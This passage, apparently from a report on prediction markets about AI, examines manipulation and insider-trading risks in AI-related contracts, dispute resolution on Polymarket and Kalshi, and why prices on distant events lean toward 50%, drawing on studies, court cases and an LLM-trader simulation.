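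No public evidence shows that a bettor has rigged Arena to win an AI contract. The closest parallel is in music, where listeners' behaviour determines chart rankings that people can bet on through Kalshi. In July 2026, Spotify removed more than 500,000 streams of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" after its sudden rise on the US daily chart coincided with unusual betting, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity*. The false streams had already put the song at number one, and it fell to fourth after Spotify removed them. Neither Todd nor the record label appears to have been involved, according to The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026). A frequent Kalshi bettor accused other traders of using bots, but Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams* notes that nobody had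 confirmed this.

How much a manipulator could earn varies greatly between AI contracts. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* lists four contracts with a combined volume of about $8,000, which would hardly make manipulation worthwhile. The contract on OpenAI leading in April 2026 had a volume of $4.0 million. Even there, a manipulator's potential winnings would be far below that total, because buying many cheap shares would raise their price.

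A late burst of votes should also affect an established model's score less than a new model's, because the established model already has many votes. Its score therefore has some of the protection that averaging gave the Bitcoin contracts, but the contest for first place often involves a new model.

Companies can influence their scores without fake votes. Critics of Arena have objected to private testing of unreleased models and to the site showing some companies' models to voters more often than others. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, and that the large labs often have several of the best.

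If someone did rig the leaderboard, traders who noticed would bet on the rigged result. The price could then forecast very well who will be first on Arena while being a poor guide to which company has the best AI. A government that used the contract to follow the race between companies would be misled.

### Companies choose their own release dates

AI companies directly control some outcomes. Polymarket Explorer's *Next xAI Model* gives the rules for a contract on the Arena score of xAI's next release. A model counts if xAI clearly announces that the public can use it, or makes it available and labels it on its official website. If Arena has no score for the model by the end of the seventh day after release, the contract resolves NO. xAI therefore decides when to release the model and what to call it. OpenAI has even more control over Kalshi's AGI contract, which pays if the company announces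 that it has achieved AGI.

A company is unlikely to move a major launch to win these bets. The contract on GPT-5.6 coming out by 15 June 2026 had a total volume of $369,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. That sum would matter to an employee who could delay a launch by a day, but the employee could also profit simply by trading on the planned date. Nobody has shown that an AI company or employee changed a release to win a bet. Still, traders have to forecast the company's choices as well as its technology, so a low price for a release this month may only mean that the marketing department prefers to launch next month.

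### Who rules on a disputed contract?

When traders disagree about whether an event happened, the ruling decides who gets paid. Polymarket leaves disputed rulings to a system run by UMA, a separate crypto project with its own token. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis* and The Defiant describe the main steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, often about $750.
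2. Other people have two hours to challenge the proposal with a bond of their own. If nobody does, it stands.
3. After a second challenge, UMA's token holders vote, usually over about two days. People with more tokens have more votes.

In June 2026, traders disputed the outcome of about $85 million in bets on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any in May. According to a post quoted by Coinspeaker, Strategy sold some on 26 May but reported the sale only later. The proposed ruling was still NO. Traders challenged it twice, which sent the question to the token holders.

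One trader claimed to have lost $500,000. According to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, the main complaint was that Polymarket had changed the rules after people had already bet millions. That complaint could be valid even if everyone voted honestly. Still, the voters could decide a very large payout, and nothing in the process stops people with a stake in the result from voting.

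A few large holders often dominate these votes. A Wall Street Journal investigation cited by The Defiant found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. One token holder said in chat logs seen by DL News that prominent bettors often asked for votes that matched their bets. An earlier $7 million contract on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine resolved YES although no deal had been confirmed. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that a single holder used three wallets to cast about a quarter of the votes.

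Kalshi doesn't use token votes, but it has trouble with unclear events too. At the 2026 Super Bowl, the singer Cardi B danced during the halftime show, but viewers couldn't tell whether she was also singing. Kalshi decided it was too unclear whether this counted as a performance, so it settled its contract at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO (Fortune, 2026). On Polymarket, traders disputed the proposed answer of YES. Settling at the last price avoids a doubtful ruling, but it gives traders another reason to push the price. Someone who expects an unclear result could buy shares early and then try to raise the price just before trading stops.

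These disputes were about politics, crypto and entertainment, and there is no documented case of anyone buying or rigging a ruling on an AI contract. A dispute like the one over Strategy could easily arise in AI, because a lab may reach a milestone before a contract's deadline and announce it afterwards. On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually also rules on it, so traders in many of its AI markets depend on one user's judgment and honesty.

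## Do traders with inside knowledge of AI companies improve the forecasts?

Someone who knows when an AI company will release its next model can profit by buying prediction market shares before the announcement. Such trades probably make prices in some short-term AI markets more accurate, but mostly in the last days or hours before the news. They can do much less to improve a forecast about AGI in 2032, because nobody inside the companies knows that answer either.

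### One dismissal and many suspicions

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff about the firing in an internal message, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell which contracts the employee traded or whether the trades moved a price.

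The other OpenAI cases are only suspicions. In the week before the company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that it would release a new language model by the 13th. Four of them together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. The financial data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets around OpenAI events since March 2023, including the launches of Sora and GPT-5, based on each account's age, trading history and bet sizes. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI ousted its chief executive, Sam Altman, a new wallet bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded again. In the biggest cluster, 13 brand-new wallets bet $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser.

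That cluster looks suspicious, but the figure doesn't include how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome. If a similar number did, the owners of the 13 winning wallets may just have been lucky newcomers. They could also have been business partners or people who had spotted a public clue.

Prosecutors have given far more detail about a case at Google, though it concerned search rankings, not AI. In May 2026 they charged a software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 using confidential Google data and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading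 Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Google said the data came from a tool available to all its employees, according to 560 The Answer's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data*. If so, a very large number of people could have made the same bets.

Later in September, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) described another corporate case. The case matters for AI because auditors, law firms and suppliers also learn companies' secrets.

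### How early does the price reveal the secret?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want information, because it "should only increase accuracy". The gambling-law scholar I. Nelson Rose finds bets by insiders ethically repulsive but counts insiders as an advantage that prediction markets have over conventional predictors (Rose (2026)). According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to say that the exchange gives people a financial incentive to divulge information.

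Traders with inside knowledge can make a forecast more accurate, but readers benefit only if the price moves early enough for them to use it. How early it moves varies a lot among the known cases. Twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, one large bet raised the eventual winner's price from 4% to 73%. (Alexander cites an account that the trader was not an insider and had found a draft on the Nobel website.) Six new wallets made about $1.2 million betting on an American strike on Iran in February 2026. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that when one of them placed its first trade, 71 minutes before the news broke, the market price still implied only a 17% chance of a strike.

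The Google bets show that inside information sometimes does little to improve a forecast. Spagnuolo allegedly staked $937,688 that Bianca Censori, Kanye West's wife, would not be the most-searched person of 2025, at an average implied probability of about 85% (Fortune (2026)). That figure is almost certainly the chance that Censori would not come first. If it were the chance that she would, a NO share would have cost about 15 cents and the bet would have made over $5 million, more than four times the alleged profit on all the bets together. The market was therefore already mostly right about Censori, but it was badly wrong about the singer D4vd. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026), Polymarket put D4vd's chance of coming first near zero while Spagnuolo was betting, and he came first. An insider who wants to buy more shares has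 a strong incentive to keep the price low, for instance by splitting the purchase into small orders.

Insiders' bets should affect prices most visibly in thinly traded markets, where a small bet can move the price a long way. But a manipulator could cause the same jump with a bet of the same size, and people reading the forecast can't tell who placed it.

### Looking for insiders in the trading records

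Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir searched two years of Polymarket trading, up to February 2026, and flagged over 210,000 bets as suspicious. Mitts says in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* that nearly 70% of them won, for a total profit of about $143 million. But profitability was one of the features they used to select the bets, which partly explains the high win rate.

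Gómez-Cram and colleagues tested 1.72 million accounts for skill of any kind, by checking whether each account's results were better than if it had chosen the direction of its trades at random. They concluded that 3.14% of accounts, or about 54,000, accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. Only 1,950 accounts looked as if they might have traded on inside information. Even if all of them were insiders, most of the accounts that made prices accurate belonged to people who were simply good at forecasting.

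Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, which summarises both studies, took a different approach and measured how far a price had moved before the public learned the news:

leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price)

A contract that opens at 40 cents, reaches 70 cents just before a launch and then pays a dollar scores 0.5, because the price rose by 30 of the 60 cents between its opening level and the payout. The score doesn't distinguish inside information from public information. In the week before the GPT-5.5 announcement, the price rose from 64 to 93 cents, which gives a score of 0.81, but OpenAI's coding tool had publicly leaked information during that time.

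Nechepurenko tried to score 12,708 markets on military, corporate and regulatory events, where secrets seemed most likely to matter, by how far the price moved toward the outcome before the news. Only 88 could be scored, and only 12 of those gave stable results when the assumed time of the news shifted slightly. The median score was negative in every group, which means prices had typically fallen before the event that made the contracts pay. One reason is that a contract with a deadline loses value each day the event doesn't happen. Correcting for this brought the median close to zero in one group, but it stayed negative in others. These results don't show that insiders are rare, because 31 of the 32 markets in the study's list of documented insider cases couldn't be scored. The other one, on the approval of Bitcoin funds, scored 0.012, which means the price had hardly moved before the news.

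The best evidence that insiders have an edge comes from bets on war. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 52% of longshot bets on military and defence outcomes succeeded. In a later study, the group defined a longshot as a bet of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less. If the earlier figure used a similar limit, at most about 35% of these bets would have won had prices been accurate. Unlike the Unusual Whales list, this figure includes losing bets. The same count for AI release contracts would be much more informative than 77 flagged positions.

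### What insiders cost everyone else

Hanson and Oprea argued that manipulators can improve a market because their losses attract better-informed traders. Insiders may instead drive traders away. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* argues that if nobody stops insiders, market makers will widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, ordinary traders will leave, and the loss of liquidity will offset the gain in accuracy.

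A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the public thinks a model has a 50% chance of coming out this month. A fraction μ of traders know the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the release is coming, every insider wants to buy, so a request to buy is itself evidence of a release. Given such a request, the chance of a release is

(1 + μ) ÷ 2

and anyone who sells for less loses money on average. By the same reasoning, nobody should pay more than (1 − μ) ÷ 2. If 10% of traders are insiders, the best offers are 45 and 55 cents. If 30% are, they are 35 and 65. An outside analyst whose research puts the chance at 60% would buy in the first market but stay away from the second, so that research would never reach the price.

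In this model, the gap between the buy and sell offers equals μ, the share of traders who are insiders. Dubach found a typical gap of about two cents on mid-priced Polymarket contracts, which implies that at most about one trader in fifty was an insider. Most of those contracts were on crypto or sport, so AI release contracts could have a larger share of insiders. Each trade in the model also moves the price further when traders suspect that the buyer knows something, which is encouraging for people who use the price as a forecast.

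Some insiders can also influence the event they bet on. Polymarket settled a contract on a Ukrainian town using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Just before the contract resolved, an unapproved update to the map marked the town as captured by Russia. The institute later fired a staff member over the update.

Trades can also leak secrets. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes how one suspicious bet on an attack on Iran drew two copycat bets of $200,000 and $100,000 within hours. A rival AI company could similarly watch bets on a competitor's release dates and launch its own model earlier. A company worried about such leaks might tell fewer employees its plans, leaving fewer people able to warn outsiders about a dangerous model.

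### A release date compared with AGI in 2032

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) distinguishes between knowing whether an event will happen and knowing when, and points out that earlier studies of profits on Polymarket did not. Inside knowledge about AI products seems to be mostly about timing. Everyone expected OpenAI to release another model after GPT-5.1, and the staff's advantage was knowing the week.

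This advantage shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. Someone who knew OpenAI's plans a week before the GPT-5.5 announcement could have bought at 64 cents and made 56% in seven days. Now suppose an engineer at the same company sees impressive unreleased results and raises their estimate of AGI by the end of 2032 from 40% to 50%. If shares cost 40 cents, the expected gain is 25% over six years, or less than 4% a year. The engineer could also easily be wrong, because good results this year don't settle what will happen in the next five. (Long waits also distort prices in other ways, which the next section covers.)

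OpenAI's staff, for example, could have traded on the solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium problems, shortly before the company announced it in September 2026. But in November 2025, when Metaculus users expected the next Millennium problem to be solved in 2031, staff had no proof to trade on yet. They may still have had a better sense than outsiders of how fast their models were improving, but that is ordinary expertise, and they could share much of it in a survey or an essay.

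### What the rules forbid

OpenAI prohibits employees from using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". The Information reports that more companies are making sure their existing share-trading rules also cover these bets.

Kalshi bans insider trading. It suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and fined him $20,000 over near-perfect bets on MrBeast's videos, and his employer fired him (Fortune (2026)). The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* reports that Kalshi began to require employment verification in sensitive markets in June 2026 and that Polymarket has introduced safeguards of its own. Checking where traders work should catch staff who trade under their own names, but it won't catch friends they tip off.

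The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main US regulator, filed a civil complaint against Spagnuolo on the day prosecutors unsealed the criminal charges, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). Prosecutors mainly allege that Spagnuolo breached a duty by misusing an employer's secrets. That case would not apply to someone who was simply better informed than other traders, such as a person who found a public leak and bet on it.

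The CFTC is still developing its wider rules. Under a June 2026 proposal, it would consider the risk of leaks and insider misuse when reviewing contracts (Akin Gump, *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Regulating Prediction Markets*). A final rule approved in November will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Members of Congress had introduced several bills against insider trading, but none had become law by June.

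An older legal question, whether these contracts are swaps, could weaken all of this. Part of the case against Spagnuolo rests on the Commodity Exchange Act, as does the CFTC's claim to authority over the contracts as swaps. Prosecutors face the same question in the case of a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They argue that contracts on the capture are "inherently economic" and therefore swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The court has left the question for trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

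If enforcement works, traders in release contracts will rely more on public clues, and prices will probably be less accurate in the last few days before a surprise launch. The lost accuracy might matter to a journalist but would rarely affect a funder's grants. Prices at longer horizons would lose very little accuracy and might even improve if outside analysts felt safer trading.

### Which AI prices probably contain inside information

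None of the large studies measured AI contracts separately, so the last column of this table is a judgment based on who could know the answer and when.

| Contract | When an insider could know | Inside information in the price |
|---|---|---|
| A model's release date | Days or weeks ahead | Likely near the end |
| Top model on Arena this month | After private tests of a model due for release | Possible, mainly when a new model is coming |
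| A benchmark record by year end | Once a company has run the test | Possible, if it will publish the result in time |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | Shortly before the announcement | Little until then |
| AGI by 2032, announced by anyone | Nobody knows yet | Very little |

A reader who sees a sudden move in one of the first three can check whether public news, such as a leak or an unannounced model on a testing site, explains it. On Polymarket, anyone can also search the trading records for new wallets that make one large bet on an unlikely outcome shortly before a deadline.

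Even a suspicious pattern may be a coincidence. Suppose insiders trade in 5% of release contracts and always leave such a pattern, while 5% of the other contracts show one by chance. Out of 1,000 contracts, 50 would show the pattern because of insiders and about 48 by chance, so only about half of the patterns would come from insiders.

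## Why are prices on distant events biased?

Money in a prediction market contract stays there until the contract resolves or someone else buys the shares. The interest a trader gives up is tiny for a bet on next week's leaderboard, but it can be larger than the expected profit for a bet on AGI by 2030. A wrong price on a distant event can therefore last for years, even if everybody knows it is wrong.

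### A price that nobody corrects

Suppose everyone believes that an event four years away has a 5% chance of happening, and that money invested elsewhere earns 5% a year. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to 1.05⁴, or $1.2155, over those four years. A YES share pays 5 cents on average, so it is worth 5 ÷ 1.2155, or 4.1 cents, today. A NO share pays 95 cents on average, so it is worth 78.2 cents today. Buying NO at 78.2 cents is the same as selling YES at 21.8 cents.

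At any YES price from 4.1 to 21.8 cents, none of these people gains by trading. If an enthusiast has pushed YES up to 15 cents, three times what it should be, a NO share costs 85 cents and pays 95 cents on average four years later. That returns 2.8% a year, when the same money could earn 5% elsewhere. Traders could sell their NO shares early, but only to someone willing to wait for the rest of the four years. If the best offers to buy and sell YES are at 4.1 and 21.8 cents, a website that displays the midpoint will show a 13% chance for an event that everyone puts at 5%.

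Exchanges can narrow the band by paying interest on the shares people hold. Kalshi started paying it in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, and by February 2026 their rates were 3.25% and 4%, according to Maresca. At 4%, traders in the example lose only about one percentage point a year by waiting. A YES share is then worth 4.8 cents and a NO share 91.4 cents, so only prices from 4.8 to 8.6 cents can go uncorrected.

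| What traders could earn elsewhere | Interest on positions | YES prices nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | none | 4.1 to 21.8 cents |
| 5% a year | 4% | 4.8 to 8.6 cents |
| 10% a year | none | 3.4 to 35.1 cents |
| 10% a year | 4% | 4.0 to 24.1 cents |

The last row shows that even with interest, the band for someone who expects 10% a year from the stock market is about as wide as the band without interest for someone who would otherwise earn 5%.

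The interest also comes on worse terms than a bank's. Kalshi and Polymarket calculate it on the shares' current market value, so a trader who pays $500 for shares that fall to $250 earns interest on only $250. Polymarket pays interest only on a small, handpicked set of long-term political markets, according to the trading-tools vendor Quantcha, so traders in a distant AI contract on Polymarket may well earn no interest.

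### Why the error leans towards 50%

If an event has chance q, and a dollar invested elsewhere grows to G dollars by the payout, the band of uncorrected YES prices runs from

q ÷ G to 1 − (1 − q) ÷ G

and its midpoint is

½ + (q − ½) ÷ G

Because G is above 1, the midpoint of the band is closer to 50% than q is, unless q is exactly 50%, in which case the band is centred on the right price. Most of the band is above 5 cents for an event with a 5% chance, and below 95 cents for an event with a 95% chance.

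The band shows which errors can last, but not where the price will settle. Antweiler argued in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012) that the price moves towards 50%, because people betting on the two sides put different amounts of money at risk. Suppose an event two years away has a 20% chance of happening, and money invested elsewhere would grow by 10.25% in that time. If YES is 2 cents too cheap, at 18 cents, buyers can expect a return of 11.1%, so they buy and the price recovers. If YES is 2 cents too expensive, at 22 cents, correcting it means buying NO for 78 cents when it is worth 80. That returns only 2.6%, so traders leave the price alone. At a price of 80 cents the reverse is true. NO is then the cheaper side, so traders correct prices that are too high.

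Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, reached a similar conclusion by asking who would trade at a given price. At price p, people stay out if their belief q satisfies

1 − (1 − p) × G < q < p × G

Suppose YES costs 20 cents in a four-year market and traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere. Anyone who puts the chance between 2.8% and 24.3% does better by staying out. Sceptics must put the chance more than 17 points below the price before a trade is worthwhile, while believers need to put it only a little more than 4 points above. This difference alone doesn't raise the price, because each believer who stays out would have bought more shares at 20 cents than a sceptic would have bought at 80 cents. Page and Clemen show that the price does rise if more people hold beliefs just below it than just above it, as happens at a low price when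 opinions follow an ordinary bell curve.

### The evidence from Intrade

Page and Clemen tested the idea on 1,787 markets from Intrade, an online exchange for sport, politics and other events. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007, typically lasted months, and had more than 500,000 trades in total. Many depended on the same event, such as the 2004 presidential election, so the researchers sorted the markets into 597 groups and sampled the same number of trades from each.

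Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time, so prices were too close to 50%. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. It was strongest in politics, where events priced at 20 cents happened only 10.9% of the time. Markets with more trading were not significantly better calibrated. Le's much larger study of Kalshi, described earlier, found the same bias in five of its six subjects for prices more than a month ahead.

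Some patient traders could probably have profited from the bias. Page and Clemen used the older half of their markets to find a strategy and the newer half to test it. Buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every one below it earned 9.55% on average. The profit disappeared for traders who needed 25% a year to make the wait worthwhile, but that is a high return to require.

Intrade's prices on distant events were biased even though it paid interest on balances above $20,000. One reason may be that most traders had less than that. Another is that skilled traders can earn more by moving their money from one short bet to the next. A trader who makes 2% on each of five successive bets in a year earns about 10%, so a contract that ties up the money all year has to return at least that much to be as attractive.

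The theory fails for prices near 0 and 100 cents. It implies that when money elsewhere earns 5%, nobody should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract a year from paying out. Traders did pay more, and prices at the extremes appeared well calibrated. Page and Clemen suspect that the traders who remain at these prices enjoy gambling or want to influence what others see. In a contract on AGI, they might be people who want the public to take AI more or less seriously.

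### The market on the return of Jesus Christ

In 2025 Polymarket offered a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. For months NO traded at around 96 cents, which would ordinarily mean a 4% chance that he would. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, a study from the Technical University of Munich, use the contract to illustrate a different way of reading prices:

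P = E[X] · D(τ)

A share's price is P = D(τ) × E[X], where E[X] is the probability that the share will pay out, τ is the time until it does, and D(τ) is what a certain dollar at that date is worth to traders today. If traders were certain that NO would win when it traded at 96 cents, E[X] was 1 and D(τ) was 0.96. The 4-cent gap below $1 was then a settlement discount, the part of a price that reflects the wait instead of the odds. Someone who bought NO at that price earned about 4.2%.

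Neyman (2025), in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, explains why nobody pushed the YES price on Christ's return down to 1%. In March 2025, when YES was at 3%, that would have required locking up more than $1 million until the end of the year for a return of about 1%. A commenter on the essay calculated that even at the going price, NO paid 3.6% a year, while one-year US Treasury bills paid about 4%. By the end of the year, people had bet about $3.3 million on the question and NO had earned an annual gain of 5.5%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

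YES shares cannot be discounted as well. If they were, a YES share with chance q would cost q × D and a NO share would cost (1 − q) × D, so a pair would cost D, or 96 cents. But Polymarket lets anyone exchange a pair for a dollar immediately, so traders would buy pairs until the price rose back to a dollar. A 4-cent discount on NO therefore adds 4 cents to the price of YES, which makes an event with almost no chance of happening appear to have a 4% chance.

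The same thing happens in election markets. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a blog post, notes that contracts on candidates with no chance, such as Hillary Clinton in 2024, can cost 4 or 5 cents early in a campaign because betting against them pays no more than a savings account. A company with no hope of leading in AI could appear to have a similar chance in a year-long contract.

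Neyman's favoured explanation for why people bought YES on the return of Jesus is that some may have been shrewdly betting that NO holders would later need cash for other bets and would sell at a loss to get it. This had happened before the 2024 election. A week before the vote, YES shares on Kamala Harris winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents. On election day they cost about 1.5 cents, because people who had bet against her wanted their money back to bet elsewhere. Anyone who had bought at 0.3 cents could sell for five times as much, even though her chances hadn't improved.

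Even the price on an absurd event can reflect more than a settlement discount. Gizmodo reports that bettors pushed up the odds of Christ's return in the 2026 version of the contract because a second market paid out if those odds went above 5%.

### How large is the discount?

If traders are practically certain of an outcome, E[X] is close to 1 and the price reveals D. Gebele and Matthes searched Polymarket's contracts up to the end of 2025 for ones in which YES or NO had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. These included contracts on whether the Earth is flat and whether US inflation would exceed 8.1% in 2025. For each length of time until resolution, they used only the highest prices, assuming that traders had the least doubt about those outcomes. They then converted each price into a yearly rate of return.

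Before any adjustment, shares priced at 90 cents or more paid out more often than their prices implied, and the gap grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days of waiting. The researchers divided each price by D and measured how much of that pattern was left. They repeated this for three estimates of D, which differed in how strictly they selected the highest prices.

| Prices used to estimate D | Average yearly rate | Growth of the gap per 100 days | Pattern removed |
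|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | — | 1.7 points | — |
| The highest price at each horizon | 3.06% | 0.9 points | 47.8% |
| Cut-off for the top 0.1% | 4.36% | 0.7 points | 60.2% |
| Cut-off for the top 0.5% | 6.89% | 0.2 points | 87.6% |

The adjustment removed between 48% and 88% of the horizon pattern. It removed 56% to 93% when the researchers estimated D from one set of events and applied it to others, so the reduction was not simply due to testing D on the same events used to estimate it.

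The upper figures probably overstate the cost of waiting. A lower cut-off includes contracts that traders really doubted, and the method then treats their doubt as a discount for waiting. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge this. They also excluded contracts whose price later reversed sharply, and in many of those the doubt had been justified. Excluding them makes the remaining favourites look more underpriced than they were. The lowest estimate, a cost of about 3% a year that explains half of the pattern, is less affected by the first problem.

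The adjustment also improved overall accuracy only slightly. For prices more than 180 days ahead, it reduced calibration error by 20% but lowered the Brier score only from 0.1070 to 0.1063. Most of the error in those forecasts came from uncertainty about the events, which correcting for interest cannot remove.

The discount also depends on the type of contract. In some Polymarket events with several possible winners, traders can exchange NO shares on several candidates for cash and YES shares on the rest. With three candidates, a NO on A and a NO on B together pay two dollars if C wins and one dollar otherwise, so Polymarket lets the holder swap them for a dollar now and a YES on C. This leaves less money locked up, and the study found that near-certain contracts in these events were priced closer to a dollar, especially when there were many outcomes. If Polymarket's contracts on the leading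 AI company work this way, their discount should be small.

Near-certain shares were also priced closer to a dollar on Kalshi, which pays interest, than on Polymarket, though the two exchanges differ in many other ways. Polymarket pays interest on only some markets, which could make the bias worse in the rest. If traders can earn 4% at little risk by holding both YES and NO in a market that pays interest, they have less reason to accept a low return in one that doesn't. Gebele and Matthes see no clear sign of this yet.

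### A simulation with language-model traders

Maresca's simulation found a much smaller bias. Each of its 400 markets had ten traders, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, who each started with $10,000. The event had a true chance of either 5% or 95%, which the traders didn't know. Each trader saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability. A trader who saw 12 successes, for instance, could estimate the chance at about 6%.

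Half the markets resolved after four days and half after two years. Over two years, money outside the market would earn a safe 8% or a risky return averaging 20%. In half the markets of each length, traders also earned interest on their positions at the safe rate.

When traders earned no interest, the average gap between the final price and the true chance was 2.05 percentage points in the short markets and 2.77 in the long ones, a difference of 0.72 points. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model to these conditions had predicted a bias of about 6 points, with a 5% event trading at 11.5 cents. When traders earned interest, the difference between long and short markets fell to 0.12 points, so interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. That figure isn't comparable with the Munich study's 88%, which describes a pattern across real contracts. Even the 0.72-point difference is uncertain,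 because it shrank to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant when Maresca used the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers instead of the last trade.

The wait had a much bigger effect on how much the traders bet. They finished with 75% of their wealth in contracts in the short markets but only 17% in the long ones. Paying interest raised the share in the long markets to 62%. Maresca thinks this increase may be the more important benefit of interest, because a market with little money in it is easier to manipulate.

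In a simulation, Maresca knew the true chance and gave traders in long and short markets evidence of the same quality, so only the wait and the returns available elsewhere could explain the difference between the markets. No study of real markets can isolate these causes, because distant events there differ from near ones in many other ways.

But a simulation can't show that people would behave like GPT-5.2. Maresca's instructions stated exactly what money would earn elsewhere, which may have encouraged textbook calculations. Maresca also left out very cautious traders after they hardly bet in trial runs. Such people exist, and their absence from real exchanges is part of the problem.

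The simulated traders also had good, unbiased evidence and traded only for profit, so little pushed prices far from the truth. The band in the worked example shows how large an error can survive, but traders must first push the price that far from the truth. In a real AGI contract, enthusiasts, gamblers and perhaps manipulators can do that, and nobody can see 200 draws from the true distribution.

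Maresca suggests that much of the apparent mispricing in real long-term markets may be legitimate uncertainty, but that can't fully explain the Intrade results. Well-calibrated traders get worse Brier scores when outcomes are more uncertain, but events they price at 20 cents should still happen about 20% of the time, not 15%. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, since Maresca tested only chances of 5% and 95%, and Page and Clemen also found little bias at the extremes.

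### Correcting the price of an AI contract

Kalshi's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030 was at 44% in April 2026, according to Solflare, with about 3.7 years left. Page and Clemen's formula gives the range of beliefs that would give traders no reason to move this price. If traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere and Kalshi pays 3.25%, then G, the growth of money invested elsewhere relative to money held on Kalshi, is (1.05 ÷ 1.0325)^3.7, or 1.064. If everyone in the market held the same belief, it could therefore be anywhere from 40% (1 − 0.56 × 1.064) to 47% (0.44 × 1.064).

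That range is narrow because Kalshi pays interest. Without the interest, the range would be 33% to 53%. If traders could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the range would be 29% to 56% even with Kalshi's interest. Nobody knows which return the people trading this contract have in mind.

The contract's rules also let YES pay out earlier than NO. If OpenAI announces AGI in 2027, YES pays out that year, but NO cannot pay out until the end of 2029. This discourages people from buying NO, which pushes the YES price up further. People who expect money to matter less after AGI have a reason not to buy YES, which pushes its price down. The next section covers that effect.

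A price of 44% is so close to 50% that the bias towards 50% hardly matters, and the midpoint of the corrected range is also about 44%. The direction of the error is easier to see in the contracts on Anthropic's value at its public offering, which Polymarket listed on 4 November 2026 with a closing date of 31 December 2027. The table assumes that traders could earn 5% elsewhere, earn no interest on their positions, and expect to wait until the closing date.

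| Anthropic's value | Market probability | Range of beliefs that fit the price | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 6.5% | 1.1% to 6.9% | 4.0% |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 65.5% | 63.5% to 69.3% | 66.4% |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 18% | 13.2% to 19.0% | 16.1% |

The correction lowers the two probabilities below 50% and raises the one above it. The changes are small in percentage points, but the least likely outcome loses more than a third of its probability. The true corrections are probably smaller, because the contract pays out sooner if Anthropic sells shares before the closing date. If traders expected a sale within three months, the midpoint for the favourite would be 65.7%, almost the same as the price. The best offers to buy and sell the favourite were 5.6 cents apart, so a reader gains little by correcting its price.

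For AI timelines, the bias matters most when people combine contracts with different deadlines. In April, Kalshi's prices for OpenAI announcing AGI were 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Prices tend to be too high for early deadlines priced below 50% and too low for later ones priced above 50%. The resulting timeline puts too much probability on AGI arriving very soon and too much on it taking decades. The bias has the least effect on the market's median, the date at which the price crosses 50%.

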